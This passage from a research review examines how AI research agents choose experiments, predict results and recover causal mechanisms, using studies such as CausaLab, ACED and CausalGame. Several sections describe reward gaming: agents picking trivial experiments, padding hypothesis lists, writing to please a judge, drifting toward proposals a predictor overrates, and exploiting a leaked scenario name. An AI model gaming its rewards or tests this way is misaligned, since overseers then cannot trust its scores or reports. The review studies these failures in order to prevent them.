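The rule therefore removed the false positives caused by searching, but the rate was still above 5%. The remaining excess may be due to chance, since the reported intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time in a larger check with 2,000 new random assignments. He and colleagues also ran the programs written under the rule on the complete data and reported the most significant result. False positives rose again, to between 8.8% and 12.1%, so the timing had prevented them, not more cautious programs.

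Across ten tasks and twelve language models, the agent also narrowed the confidence intervals by an average of 15% compared with using no predictions, about as much as adding 40% more participants would. Most of the gain came from the first program, which narrowed the intervals by 11% before the agent had seen any outcomes. The usual safe alternative, setting aside three of the ten batches for the search, made the intervals 3.5% wider than using no predictions.

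He et al. call the agent's reward causal because it favours programs that sharpen the estimate of a causal effect. But the reward measures only prediction error, and the agent never has to propose a mechanism. Its rule is still useful for testing one. Before each experiment, a research agent could fix the number of seeds, the length of training, the comparison it will make and how it will handle crashed runs.

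The rule doesn't specify which experiment to run, and it doesn't prevent the agent from selecting on noise when it picks the best of many candidates.

### A statistical model in place of explanations

An agent can also choose experiments without a causal hypothesis. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes changes and a Gaussian process chooses among them. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that learns from past results to predict a new candidate's score and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. On autoresearch, the language model lists settings it could vary in `train.py`, and the Gaussian process learns how they affect `val_bpb`. When progress stalls, the language model revises the list, for instance by adding a new component to the program.

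One of the rules the researchers tried for choosing a candidate $x$ is to maximise

$$a(x) = \mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted reward (here, minus `val_bpb`), $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and $\beta$ sets how much uncertainty counts. If $\sqrt{\beta} = 2$, a candidate with a predicted score of 0.982 ± 0.004 beats one with 0.980 ± 0.001, because it could plausibly turn out as low as 0.974.

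This rule selects for uncertainty about the score, which is different from disagreement about the cause, so it would rarely choose the equal-token run for the attention window. Using uncertainty did help find good programs, though. When Yu and colleagues chose candidates by predicted score alone, the search did well early on but levelled off at a worse result.

They also built a strong competitor without the statistical model, in which a Codex agent wrote hypotheses, tested them and regularly reflected on its whole log. The agent removed components to see whether they mattered and repeated runs to measure the noise, which was 0.0003 to 0.0005 bits per byte.

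The agent's log records an interaction between the network's width and an added memory for short sequences of tokens. At first, widening the network improved the score. After adding the memory, the agent found that the network worked better when much narrower. `val_bpb` fell from 0.991 to 0.959 during this phase. A loop that had marked the width as settled after the first tests would have missed the benefit of narrowing the network.

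| Loop | Starting `val_bpb` | Best `val_bpb` |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's loop | 1.007 | 0.977 |
| Written hypotheses and ablations | about 1.069 | 0.956 |
| Language model with Gaussian process | 1.007 | 0.934 |

Yu and colleagues' headline result is a 2.4 times greater improvement than Karpathy's simpler loop, but the loop with written hypotheses came much closer to their system. That loop ran 875 experiments, and roughly the last 500 improved the score by only about 0.003. They conclude that the agent generated plenty of ideas but had no reliable estimate of which were worth testing.

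That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it cleanly. The loop with written hypotheses started from a much worse program, and its first phase ended at 1.010, slightly above where the other two began. The results also appear to come from only one search of each kind. In the winning search, adding a memory for short token sequences improved the score by 0.0275 by itself, more than the 0.022 gap between the two best loops. A search could therefore win just by implementing one such idea a little better or finding it a little sooner.

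The results suggest that an agent doesn't need verbal explanations to decide which candidate is likely to score well, though explanations may still help it think of candidates. Inside the same statistical loop, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.9965 when it proposed changes directly, and a better 0.9825 when it first wrote down why the next experiment was worth running. In these notes, the model interpreted the search so far and did not have to state a testable mechanism, so the benefit may have come from the extra thinking.

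A Gaussian process also can't predict the effect of something that never varied in its data. If every run lasts five minutes, the data can't show which gains would survive a longer run. Yu and colleagues attribute a narrower model's gain of 0.0109 to faster steps, which allow more updates in the same time. Comparing the models after the same number of updates would test this, but a search for better scores alone provides no reason to run that comparison.

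## Training agents to predict and explain experimental results

A research agent usually starts a new problem without any information from its earlier searches. Researchers have tried to change this in two ways, both called learning. The first is to train the model, which changes its weights and so affects everything it does afterwards, but what the model has learned is hard to read from the weights. The second is to have the agent write down what it found, so that the same model, with its weights unchanged, can read the notes later. People can check, correct or delete these notes, but a note helps only if the agent finds it at the right moment and can tell whether it applies.

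### What to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training adjusts its weights to make the answers with the highest reward more likely. Training a model to give causal explanations this way requires deciding what to reward.

One option is to reward the agent for accurate predictions. If an experiment's average result is $m$, its noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the agent predicts $\hat y$, the expected squared error is $(\hat y - m)^2 + \sigma^2$. An agent that also chooses the experiments can bring the first term close to zero by renaming a variable and predicting no change. So either someone else has to choose the experiments, or the agent should earn a reward only when it beats a simple forecast.

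Rewarding the information gained from each experiment discourages pointless runs, but the amount gained depends on which explanations are listed. If two explanations are equally likely, finding out which is right gains 1 bit. An agent that adds 14 silly explanations and gives all 16 the same probability gains 3 bits by ruling out the 14, without settling the original question. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) prevents this by using a fixed list, and it averages the reward over all hypotheses and outcomes so that a lucky result earns nothing extra. Real research has no such list. Even with one, an agent could ask good questions and still never reach an answer, so *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026), which trains models on the game 20 Questions, adds a separate reward for naming the hidden object.

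Rewarding only the final answer can fail to teach agents to gather information. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026), the reward rose during training while the information the agents gathered levelled off or declined. The agents were bad at updating their beliefs, so a good question rarely led to a better answer, and training did little to encourage good questions.

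In a simulated world, the agent can be rewarded for mechanism recovery, meaning how closely its causal account matches the true one. An agent can exploit this reward too if it is poorly designed. For example, ten variables have 90 possible causal arrows between them, and if only nine exist, an agent that claims there are none is right about 90% of them. The agent may also learn patterns specific to the program that generates the worlds, such as frequent use of certain equations, that wouldn't help it elsewhere.

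There is very little evidence on whether training in such worlds improves real research. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) trains a language model to choose interventions, and argues that scientific text has already taught language models much about what affects what. That is a reason to expect some transfer, but the trained model still needs to be tested on a real research task.

The remaining option is to have a language model rate the explanations, but the agent may then learn to write whatever the judge rates highly. Current judges are also unreliable. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models choose between safety research proposals in 92 pairs that researchers had scored. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human.

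Each of these rewards is a score, so an agent can overfit it just as it can overfit `val_bpb`. Overfitting a training reward may do more damage, because a bad habit learned in training affects every later project.

### How well models predict results

Prediction is the easiest of these abilities to test. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight small machine-learning contests. They asked for half of the changes to raise the score and half to lower it without sabotage. Five models then received the task, the program, its score and the exact change, and predicted the new score.

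| Model | Squared correlation with actual changes ($R^2$) | Correct direction | Predicted change per unit of actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

All five models underestimated large changes, but their predictions could still help an agent choose which ideas to run. If changes and predictions follow a normal distribution, the idea with the highest prediction achieves, on average, $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's gain over the average idea. For Opus 5.5, that is 70%. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so noise in the results accounts for some of the errors.

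The accuracy figures for direction are less impressive than they look, because guessing from the proposer's intent alone would have been right about 74% of the time. Of the changes intended to help, 88% did so when Fable 5.1 proposed them, 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 52% for Kimi K3. Of those intended to harm, 15%, 15% and 27% helped, respectively. The five models were not given the intent, but the best of them was only 8 points more accurate than this guess.

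*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang et al., January 2026) tested models on an easier task, predicting which of two programs scores higher. It used 18,438 pairs built from 895 agent-written programs. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, compared with 50.8% for always choosing the more complex program. Each program appears in about 41 pairs, so they provide less evidence than 18,438 independent pairs would.

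Zheng and colleagues also varied what the model could read. Its accuracy was 56.7% when it read only the task description and code, and 61.3% when it also read a written report on the data. Accuracy was 56.8% when the report described the wrong data, so the model used the report's content. The model was much worse at ranking longer lists, where it put the best program first 31.1% of the time.

Those models had no special training for the task. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas from conference papers, with each pair labelled to show which idea had worked better. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that each included an idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 77.0%. On 45 pairs about natural language processing, their full system, which also searched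 the literature, was right on 29, compared with 22 for majority votes of five experts.

Wen and colleagues asked the model about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Guessing at random each time would score 25% under this rule, so the untrained model's 51.4% is above chance. Part of the gain from training may come from more consistent answers.

Smaller models can learn the task too. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small trained models matched or beat the leading general-purpose models, though only on language-processing benchmarks.

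### Why a good prediction is not an explanation

In Wen and colleagues' study, the model that reached 77% accuracy had learned to answer without giving reasons. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering yielded only 48%. They suspect the reasoning used for training was poor because the untrained model had written it. A model can therefore learn to predict well without producing any explanation that someone could test.

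Zheng and colleagues credit their models with causal reasoning, partly because the models beat the complexity rule even when two programs were about equally complex. This rules out the shortcut of relying on complexity alone, but a model could also do well by knowing which algorithms usually win on which kinds of data, without knowing why.

One of the most accurate predictions in Bansal and colleagues' study was about a change that would not help in practice. The task was to predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum would succeed, and one proposal added a column recording whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. Presumably a giver's name exists only if somebody gave a pizza, so the column reveals the answer. New requests have no giver yet, so the column would not improve predictions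 for them.

The shorter attention window raises the same problem. A model may correctly predict that the shorter window will lower `val_bpb` without identifying whether the cause is speed or better learning. To learn to distinguish the two, the model would have to train on experiments like the equal-token run, and the records of ordinary loops contain few of those.

### When an agent trains against a predictor

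Reinforcement learning needs thousands of results, so using real experiments takes a great deal of compute. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* that a typical reinforcement learning run would take more than a million GPU-hours if every experiment trained a 486-million-parameter model. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose changes to the training of small language models, with a second model's predictions as the reward. The predictor, GPT-6 Sol, had the records of 100 real experiments in its prompt.

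With those records fixed, the predictor at first identified the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end of a longer run, its accuracy had fallen to 37%, worse than chance. Training had shifted the agent towards proposals that the predictor overrated. For example, the predictor predicted that one optimizer change would help when it did considerable harm, and that change rose from 30% to 79% of the proposals for that group of models.

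Lin and colleagues fixed this by occasionally running the proposals with the highest predictions and adding the real results to the predictor's records. The predictor's accuracy then stayed above 60%, and the share of the harmful change fell to 8%. On held-out tasks, the trained agent's proposals improved the score by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.006 for GPT-6 Sol with 300 real records. The gain was 0.015 when the same number of real runs were all chosen in advance.

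The skill also transferred to a family of models that Lin and colleagues had left out of the training. The average gain there was 0.054, compared with 0.022 for GPT-6 Sol with records. This is good evidence that training can improve an agent's choice of experiments. But Lin and colleagues rewarded the agent only for predicted gains, plus a small bonus for variety, and did not test whether it could explain the gains.

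Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, write the predicted score as

$$\hat r = r + b + \xi,$$

where $r$ is the real score, $b$ is a systematic bias and $\xi$ is random noise. Smaller training steps reduce the effect of the noise. The bias puts a term in their bound on the final error that no amount of further training removes.

They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent on machine-learning contests and measured its average position on the human leaderboards, as a percentile.

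| Reward | Percentile on held-out contests | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Real runs | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predictions only | 16.1 | 330 |
| Corrected predictions, with about 10% real runs | 21.6 | 349 |

The correction fits a non-decreasing curve from predicted scores to real ones. It can shrink an exaggerated gain, but it can't move a better candidate above a worse one that the predictor ranked higher. Only the real runs in the mix help correct such ranking errors.

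### Giving an unchanged model past results

Past results can improve a model's predictions without training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 real experiments from nine research settings and put some of the records in Claude Opus 5's prompt. Averaged over five settings, the rank correlation between its predictions and the results of new experiments rose from 0.506 to 0.774. In a separate test, records from other settings raised the correlation from 0.628 to 0.729. In one setting, adding records without more reasoning raised it from 0.609 to 0.892, while more reasoning without records raised it only to 0.648.

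But old results can mislead when conditions change. Variants of the optimizer Muon had improved the score in most of the other settings' records, so a simple statistical method that averages similar past experiments predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte for a Muon variant in the nanochat setting. But nanochat already used Muon, and the change made the score 0.036 worse. Opus 5, without seeing any records, had predicted that the score would get 0.035 worse. A useful lesson from the records would have included the reason for the earlier gains, which was that Muon had replaced a weaker optimizer.

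### Experimental Experience Modeling

In *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) store such conditions with each result. Each entry pairs an experiment's record with a short lesson on when the finding applies, what the experiment supports, and what it implies for allocating resources later.

Before a full experiment, the agent looks up relevant entries in the library and decides whether they provide enough evidence to pursue, revise or reject the idea. If they don't, it names the missing evidence and runs a pilot experiment of at most 120 seconds to get it. The results of pilots and full experiments then go into the library.

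Wei and colleagues tested the system on 25 machine-learning topics. A language model graded the code, its execution and the analysis of results, and the analysis counted for half the grade.

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.674 |
| Records without written lessons | 0.649 |
| No pilot experiments | 0.565 |
| No library of past experiments | 0.506 |
| AutoResearchClaw, the best rival | 0.596 |

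The full system also used 11% fewer tokens than AutoResearchClaw. Most of its higher score came from the analysis of results, where it scored 0.582 and AutoResearchClaw scored 0.442.

The written lessons contributed little beyond the records. This fits the finding in *Meta-Harness* that full traces helped an agent far more than summaries did. The other two ablations probably overstate the value of the library and the pilots. With either one removed, the system did worse than AutoResearchClaw, which has neither, so the rest of the system may depend on them. The library starts empty for each topic, and Wei and colleagues leave transfer between topics to future work.

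*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of pilot experiments. A language model chooses which of 15 candidate programs to run. On 20 tasks with ten runs each, the average score was 0.684 with random choice, 0.711 when the model only read the candidates, and 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments first. Running all 15 and keeping the best gave 0.748, ignoring the extra time this takes.

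A pilot can mislead when the effect of a change depends on the length of the run, as it did in Shen and Li's experiments. A two-minute pilot would favour changes that improve results quickly.

### CauProphet

In *CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026), the agent keeps a lasting store of explicitly causal explanations, each with a mechanism, the conditions under which it holds, a time scale, and the evidence for and against it. For a new task, the agent retrieves explanations that might apply, checks their conditions, and combines them with current evidence into a temporary account of what affects the outcome. Afterwards it can revise the store.

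For a causal relationship under fixed conditions, the system calculates

$$L = h + \sum_{\text{for}} w_i - \sum_{\text{against}} w_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}},$$

where $h$ reflects the initial confidence, each $w_i$ is 0.5, 1 or 2 depending on how strong the model thinks the evidence is, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the relationship holds. With medium initial confidence, $h$ is 0.75 and $p$ is 68%. One strong piece of contrary evidence lowers $L$ to −1.25 and $p$ to 22%, and the agent stops retrieving relationships whose $L$ is not above zero. HypoExplore, by contrast, needs four full-strength contradictions to refute a new hypothesis. But the model assigns the weights, so a confident misreading counts as much as a decisive experiment.

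Wu and Lu tested the agent on formulas that rank Chinese stocks by expected next-day return. It worked through two series of six half-years and received feedback after committing to each formula. The average rank correlation with actual returns was 0.0515, 25% higher than the 0.0411 for an agent with ordinary text notes.

Nearly all of that advantage came from one half-year, in which the agent with text notes chose a formula that scored −0.051. Over the other five periods of that series, the two agents averaged 0.0725 and 0.0722. In the other series, the agent with text notes did slightly better. CauProphet kept the same formula throughout the series it won, so revising explanations can't account for its lead there. CauProphet also used nearly twice as many tokens.

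In another test, both agents searched the same historical data five times. CauProphet's score on held-out data rose from 0.0421 to 0.0482, while the agent with text notes stayed at 0.0419. The agent with text notes tried only two formulas in each of the last two rounds, compared with CauProphet's 18. The causal notes may have given CauProphet better reasons to continue, but the test doesn't show whether its score rose because its explanations were better or because it made more attempts.

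CauProphet also forecast 24 real-world events as news came in. Before the outcomes were known, its most likely answer was right 28.6% of the time, compared with 21.3% and 22.0% for two agents without its causal memory. By the day of the outcome, all three were right on seven of the 24.

The ablations come from a simulated drone game in which the agent studies past flights, runs interventions and commits to a design. The table shows the average percentage of drones that survived.

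| Scenario | Full system | Causal calculation tools only | No causal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna trap | 86.4 | 78.7 | 73.4 |
| Deployment-zone trap | 79.8 | 69.6 | 65.2 |
| Weather noise | 31.7 | 22.5 | 24.0 |

The full system did best in every scenario, but each result is an average of only three runs, with standard deviations of up to 15 points. Wu and Lu removed the lasting explanations, the temporary account and the tool for comparing hypotheses together. They did not test a version that keeps its explanations but never revises them.

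## Testing agents where the true mechanism is known

In real research, nobody can look up why a change helped. Koo and colleagues could present their hypothesis about global shape tokens as confirmed even though the published code pointed to a more likely cause. In a simulated world, the designer writes the structural causal model in advance, so a program can compare the agent's explanation with the true mechanism and score it separately from the final answer. The designer can also calculate the result of every experiment the agent didn't run, which shows what evidence the agent missed. To keep agents from relying on what they have read, designers usually invent variable names or assign causal roles at random.

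Many of these tests score the arrows in the agent's causal graph. Suppose the true graph has five arrows, and the agent lists four, of which three are right. Its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67.$$

Another measure, the structural Hamming distance, counts missing, extra and reversed arrows. In this example, the distance is 3 if the wrong arrow joins two unconnected variables and 2 if it reverses a true arrow.

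### Correct predictions from wrong graphs

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, put the agent in an imaginary laboratory full of crystals. Each crystal has properties such as temperature and conductivity, and a resonance frequency that depends on some of them, for example

$$\text{frequency} = 20 + 2 \times \text{temperature} + 1 \times \text{conductivity}.$$

The agent usually starts with two earlier measurements. It can then experiment on one crystal by adjusting one property at a time, up to 20 times in a world with six variables. It then has to predict the frequency of another crystal that obeys the same equations and whose other properties it can see. An adjustment shifts a property's base value, but other properties still influence that property, so this is a weaker intervention than $do(X = x)$.

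At every step the agent fills in a record with five fields: memory, thought, past data, hypothesis and planned experiment. Only the hypothesis counts towards the mechanism score. It must follow a fixed format that lists the arrows, the equation for the frequency and the coefficients, so a program can score it without interpreting prose.

The table shows how GPT-5.2 did in worlds with six variables.

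| Evidence | Correct predictions | F1 for the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observations and the agent's own experiments | 80% | 0.80 |

The agent predicted better when it couldn't experiment, but got much more of the graph wrong. Prediction requires only the equation for the frequency. With six variables, a linear equation has at most six unknowns, so six sufficiently varied measurements without noise are enough to solve it. The solution doesn't show whether temperature affects conductivity or the other way round. The design of the task therefore partly explains the gap between prediction and graph accuracy, but the gap would still matter to anyone who wanted to know what heating a crystal does.

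An agent can also identify which properties matter without working out how they matter. When Yang and colleagues replaced the linear equations with quadratic ones, GPT-5-mini recovered the arrows in the causal graph about as well as before, but its prediction accuracy fell from 48% to 24%.

Many failures came from stopping too early. Agents left about half of their experiments unused, and failed runs tended to end with hypotheses that contradicted the agent's own data. Having GPT-5-mini check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60% in worlds with four variables. That is six more successes across 50 worlds, each run once. The standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so chance could explain much of the gain.

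### Repairing a system and explaining the repair

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to repair a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. The agent can run 15 experiments, each measuring 400 units, and has about 25 controls to choose from. Some controls act on the hidden cause, while others relieve only the symptoms, do harm or have no effect.

Let $U(a)$ be the average true outcome under repair $a$, $U(\varnothing)$ the outcome without a repair, and $a^\star$ the best repair the simulator can find. The agent's repair recovers the share

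$$B(a) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{U(a) - U(\varnothing)}{U(a^\star) - U(\varnothing)}\right)$$

of the possible benefit. The fix rate is the percentage of worlds in which this share is at least 0.9. In one greenhouse, watering the plants about 26 times a day instead of 12 raises the weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre, so a passing repair has to reach about 1,005.

Acceptance also requires a correct causal account. The agent has to name a measurable sign of the hidden cause, list the signals that correlate with the outcome without affecting it, and give the direction in which each effective control works. Its average score on these items must be at least 0.8. If there is only one effective control, giving the wrong direction for it limits the average to two thirds, so the account fails.

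The three leading models each attempted the same 54 worlds three times.

| Model | Fix rate in each run | Acceptance rate in each run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50%, 59%, 50% | 41%, 48%, 39% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50%, 35%, 46% | 43%, 22%, 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39%, 35%, 39% | 17%, 17%, 19% |

In two runs of the same test, GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 27 worlds and then 19. The other nine models ran only once, so small differences between them mean little. Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 in acceptance is much larger than the variation between runs.

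The simulator can grade every experiment as if it were the final repair, so Chen and colleagues could see where each attempt went wrong. In their first runs, the two GPT-6 models tested an effective control in the helpful direction in nearly 90% of worlds, while Opus 5.5 did so in only 44%. But the GPT-6 models tried a complete working repair in only 44% to 50% of worlds, usually because they lacked the right dose or a second control. Across all twelve models, agents that had tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct causal account.

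No model repaired more than 6% of the worlds with two independent causes. A loop that looks for one cause and stops when the outcome improves would fail in the same way.

Agents saw only the latest result and their own notes, which may have limited some of them. Giving Astra the full history raised its acceptance rate to 56%, from 41% in its first run. Its second run had reached 48% without the full history, so the true benefit may be smaller. The full history made no difference to GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rate.

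A short script repaired 51% of the worlds, compared with Astra's average of 53%. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tested the top three and adjusted the dose. The script was poor at stating the mechanism, so a high fix rate is weak evidence of causal reasoning. The acceptance rate is a better measure.

A separate part of the benchmark asks agents specific causal questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models at answering them, but it repaired almost none of the failing systems. The repair task required it to decide for itself what to test.

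### Collecting evidence and interpreting it

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate designing experiments from analysing them. Its agents have to find the direct causes of an outcome, and every observation and experiment uses up part of a limited budget.

In one study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received ready-made data on 15 systems. When each experiment varied one variable and held the others fixed, the model identified exactly the right set of direct causes in 14 systems. When it received the same amount of data from experiments that let the other variables respond freely, it succeeded in nine. If the two kinds of data were equally useful, a gap this large in favour of the controlled data would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

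The uncontrolled data accurately measured total effects rather than direct effects. Suppose $A$ affects $M$, which affects the outcome $Y$, with $M = 2A$ and $Y = 3M$. Raising $A$ by one raises $Y$ by six if $M$ can respond, but has no effect on $Y$ if the experimenter holds $M$ fixed. An agent that sees only the six-unit increase may wrongly list $A$ as a direct cause of $Y$.

Sonnet 4.6 could usually draw the right conclusion from a well-designed experiment, but it often failed to notice or correct for a poor design, even though it could have obtained more data. It also didn't design controlled experiments itself. In another study, the model ran no controlled experiments in any of 15 attempts, even though it was given the complete causal graph and only had to measure the effects.

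Liu and colleagues conclude that experiment design is the main problem. Across 3,802 attempts, they attribute 94.4% of the errors they could classify to it. But for this figure they counted only experiments as evidence. Every variable in these worlds is visible, so an ordinary regression on passive observations can also identify the direct causes. When they ran that regression on observations the agents had already collected, and counted its correct answers as evidence available to the agents, the share of errors due to design fell from 94.0% to 31.3%. Another 65% became cases in which the agent had enough data but did not draw the right conclusion.

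Liu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because the agents never ran the regression, but it suggests that many agents failed at analysis too. A script that used only such regressions found the right causes in 296 of 300 trials. Six language models, given larger budgets on the same systems, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts.

A budget 125 times larger raised the agent's success rate from 17% to 78% without improving its methods. It still ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts. Limiting how many samples it could buy at once did improve its methods, raising the share of attempts with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73% and the success rate from 21% to 64%.

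Written instructions also led three models that had never run controlled experiments to start running them. Given a five-step procedure, the models averaged between 2.7 and 4.5 controlled experiments per attempt and succeeded in 87%, 73% and 40% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% without the procedure. Liu and colleagues conclude that instructions can instil the behaviour but not the capability. That seems too pessimistic, since two other models that ran controlled experiments without being told to succeeded in only 60% and 53% of attempts.

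### Seeing only the drones that survive

Missing data can also mislead an agent. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent designs drones by dividing protection among seven parts, such as the engine, wings and antenna. It can test 200 drones in up to ten batches before submitting one design, which the simulator flies 1,000 times. The agent learns how many drones survived each test batch, but sees the damage only on the survivors.

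In the scenario called Antenna Trap, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones that lose their antennas in storms are more likely to survive. As an invented example, suppose storms destroy half the antennas, and 80% of the drones without a working antenna survive, compared with 40% of the others. Two thirds of the survivors then have a broken antenna. The best design gives the antenna no protection, although the obvious response is to strengthen it. If every antenna survived the storms, overall survival would drop from 60% to 40%.

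An agent can discover this by varying the antenna's protection and comparing the survival rates of whole batches. It can also find a weak antenna by luck, so Chen and colleagues score the explanation separately. Language models grade the agent's report out of 16 points, of which 11 are for causal reasoning. To earn those, the report has to identify the mechanism, avoid the trap and explain the steps between cause and effect.

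The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged a survival rate of 68.0%, while the best possible designs reach 78% to 85% in most scenarios. Only 5% to 7% of attempts earned credit for causal reasoning. The three grading models' scores for this reasoning agreed only moderately, but the designs also show a lack of understanding. In about 10% of attempts at the antenna scenarios, the agent found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one.

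The game also provides some evidence that understanding the mechanism helps agents avoid choosing designs that were just lucky in testing. If an agent tests 20 drones at a time, the measured survival rate for a design with a true rate of 80% has a standard error of about 9 points. Among designs that reached 75% to 85% in testing, those with a good causal explanation scored 3.0 points higher in the final evaluation than in testing, while the others scored 4.5 points lower. However, few attempts had a good explanation, and the agents that produced one may have been more careful in other ways.

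A simulated world measures causal reasoning only if the agent has no easier way to find the answer. An early version of the game accidentally revealed the scenario's name. One agent saw the words "trap" and "env_shift" in it and inferred that conditions would change before the final evaluation. Agents' survival rates in the affected trials averaged 18.5 points higher than in trials run after Chen and colleagues removed the name, so their main results come from the corrected version.

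### From decisive evidence to the wrong diagnosis

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) followed agents step by step to find where their reasoning fails. The agents diagnose simulated organisms, each with 20 genes in a hidden network and one fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, that makes a visible trait abnormal. An agent has 31 experiments in which it can suppress or boost genes. It must commit to a diagnosis before it tests a cure, so it can't adjust the diagnosis to fit a cure that worked.

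Claude Opus 4.6 cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Sonnet 4.6 also cured all 20 and correctly diagnosed 35%. A cure can work without addressing the fault. For example, if a faulty gene makes another gene overactive, suppressing the second gene may restore the trait.

Lack of evidence doesn't explain most of the wrong diagnoses. The available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms in the full study. Agents chose experiments that would separate the true fault from a rival 24.1% of the time, not much better than the 19.2% for random choice. But they ran so many experiments that 91% of the relevant attempts included at least one such result. Agents still gave the right diagnosis in only 30% of those attempts.

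Gogleva and colleagues then gave seven models evidence from recorded attempts and gradually removed the help that came with it.

| What the model received | Accuracy, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two suspected faults, and what each fault predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, two suspected faults, and what each fault predicts | 88–100% |
| The full record and two suspected faults | 51–74% |
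| The full record only | 37–77% |

When the models had each explanation's predictions, they could find a decisive result in a record of about 22 experiments and interpret it correctly. Without the predictions, their accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing between two explanations. The agents therefore seem to have trouble working out what each explanation predicts, which they must also do to write a useful falsifier.

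The test may exaggerate the weakness. To derive the predictions, a model had to infer how the hidden network behaved, and it had to answer within 1,024 tokens. Qwen 3.5 also chose correctly between two possible faults only 53% of the time, but named the right fault 77% of the time when it had no list to choose from. The difficulty of deriving predictions can't explain that difference, because naming the fault without a list should be harder.

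If the diagnosis is right, a program could take over this step. EvoSCM already works this way because it stores its hypotheses as equations. It did much worse when Zhao and colleagues replaced the equations with ordinary text.

The agent also made a correct diagnosis in 71% of attempts where it had both raised and lowered the activity of the true cause, compared with 4% where it had changed the cause in only one direction. Gogleva and colleagues note that an agent may test a gene more thoroughly because it already suspects that gene, so this doesn't show that testing in both directions would improve other diagnoses.

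### Where the tests agree

All five studies found agents that got the right result without the understanding or evidence to support it. This happened even in Causal Discovery Bench, where the answer is a list of causes. Of six models compared on the same systems, the two weakest answered 13% and 33% of the problems correctly after collecting conclusive experimental evidence on only 2% and 5% of the possible causes, respectively. A research loop that checks only the final score would miss this.

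Simple algorithms also matched or beat language models in several tests. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) found the same when agents had to recover a whole graph. A standard algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored an F1 of 42.7%, against 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.9% for GPT-5.4. Randomly drawn graphs scored 23.6%, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance. The language models' graphs tended to have too many arrows. A research agent could use a standard algorithm to analyse its data and concentrate on proposing what to measure.

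The studies disagree about agents' main weakness. Liu and colleagues say it is designing experiments, while Gogleva and colleagues find that agents fail to use the evidence they have. The regression check in Causal Discovery Bench narrows the disagreement, because it also shows that agents leave evidence unused. Both problems could arise because agents struggle to work out what each explanation predicts, which they must do to choose experiments and interpret the results. No study has tested this directly.

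The models and the worlds also differed.

| Test | Language models | Some of the newest models | Size of the worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausaLab | 4 | GPT-5.2 | 3–7 variables |
| CausalGame | 30 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 drone parts, plus hidden conditions |
| ACED (repair) | 12 | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | About 25 controls and 26 signals |
| Causal Discovery Bench | 13 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | 6–18 variables in the test of size |
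| Treating the Symptom | 7 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 | 20 genes and 3 signals |

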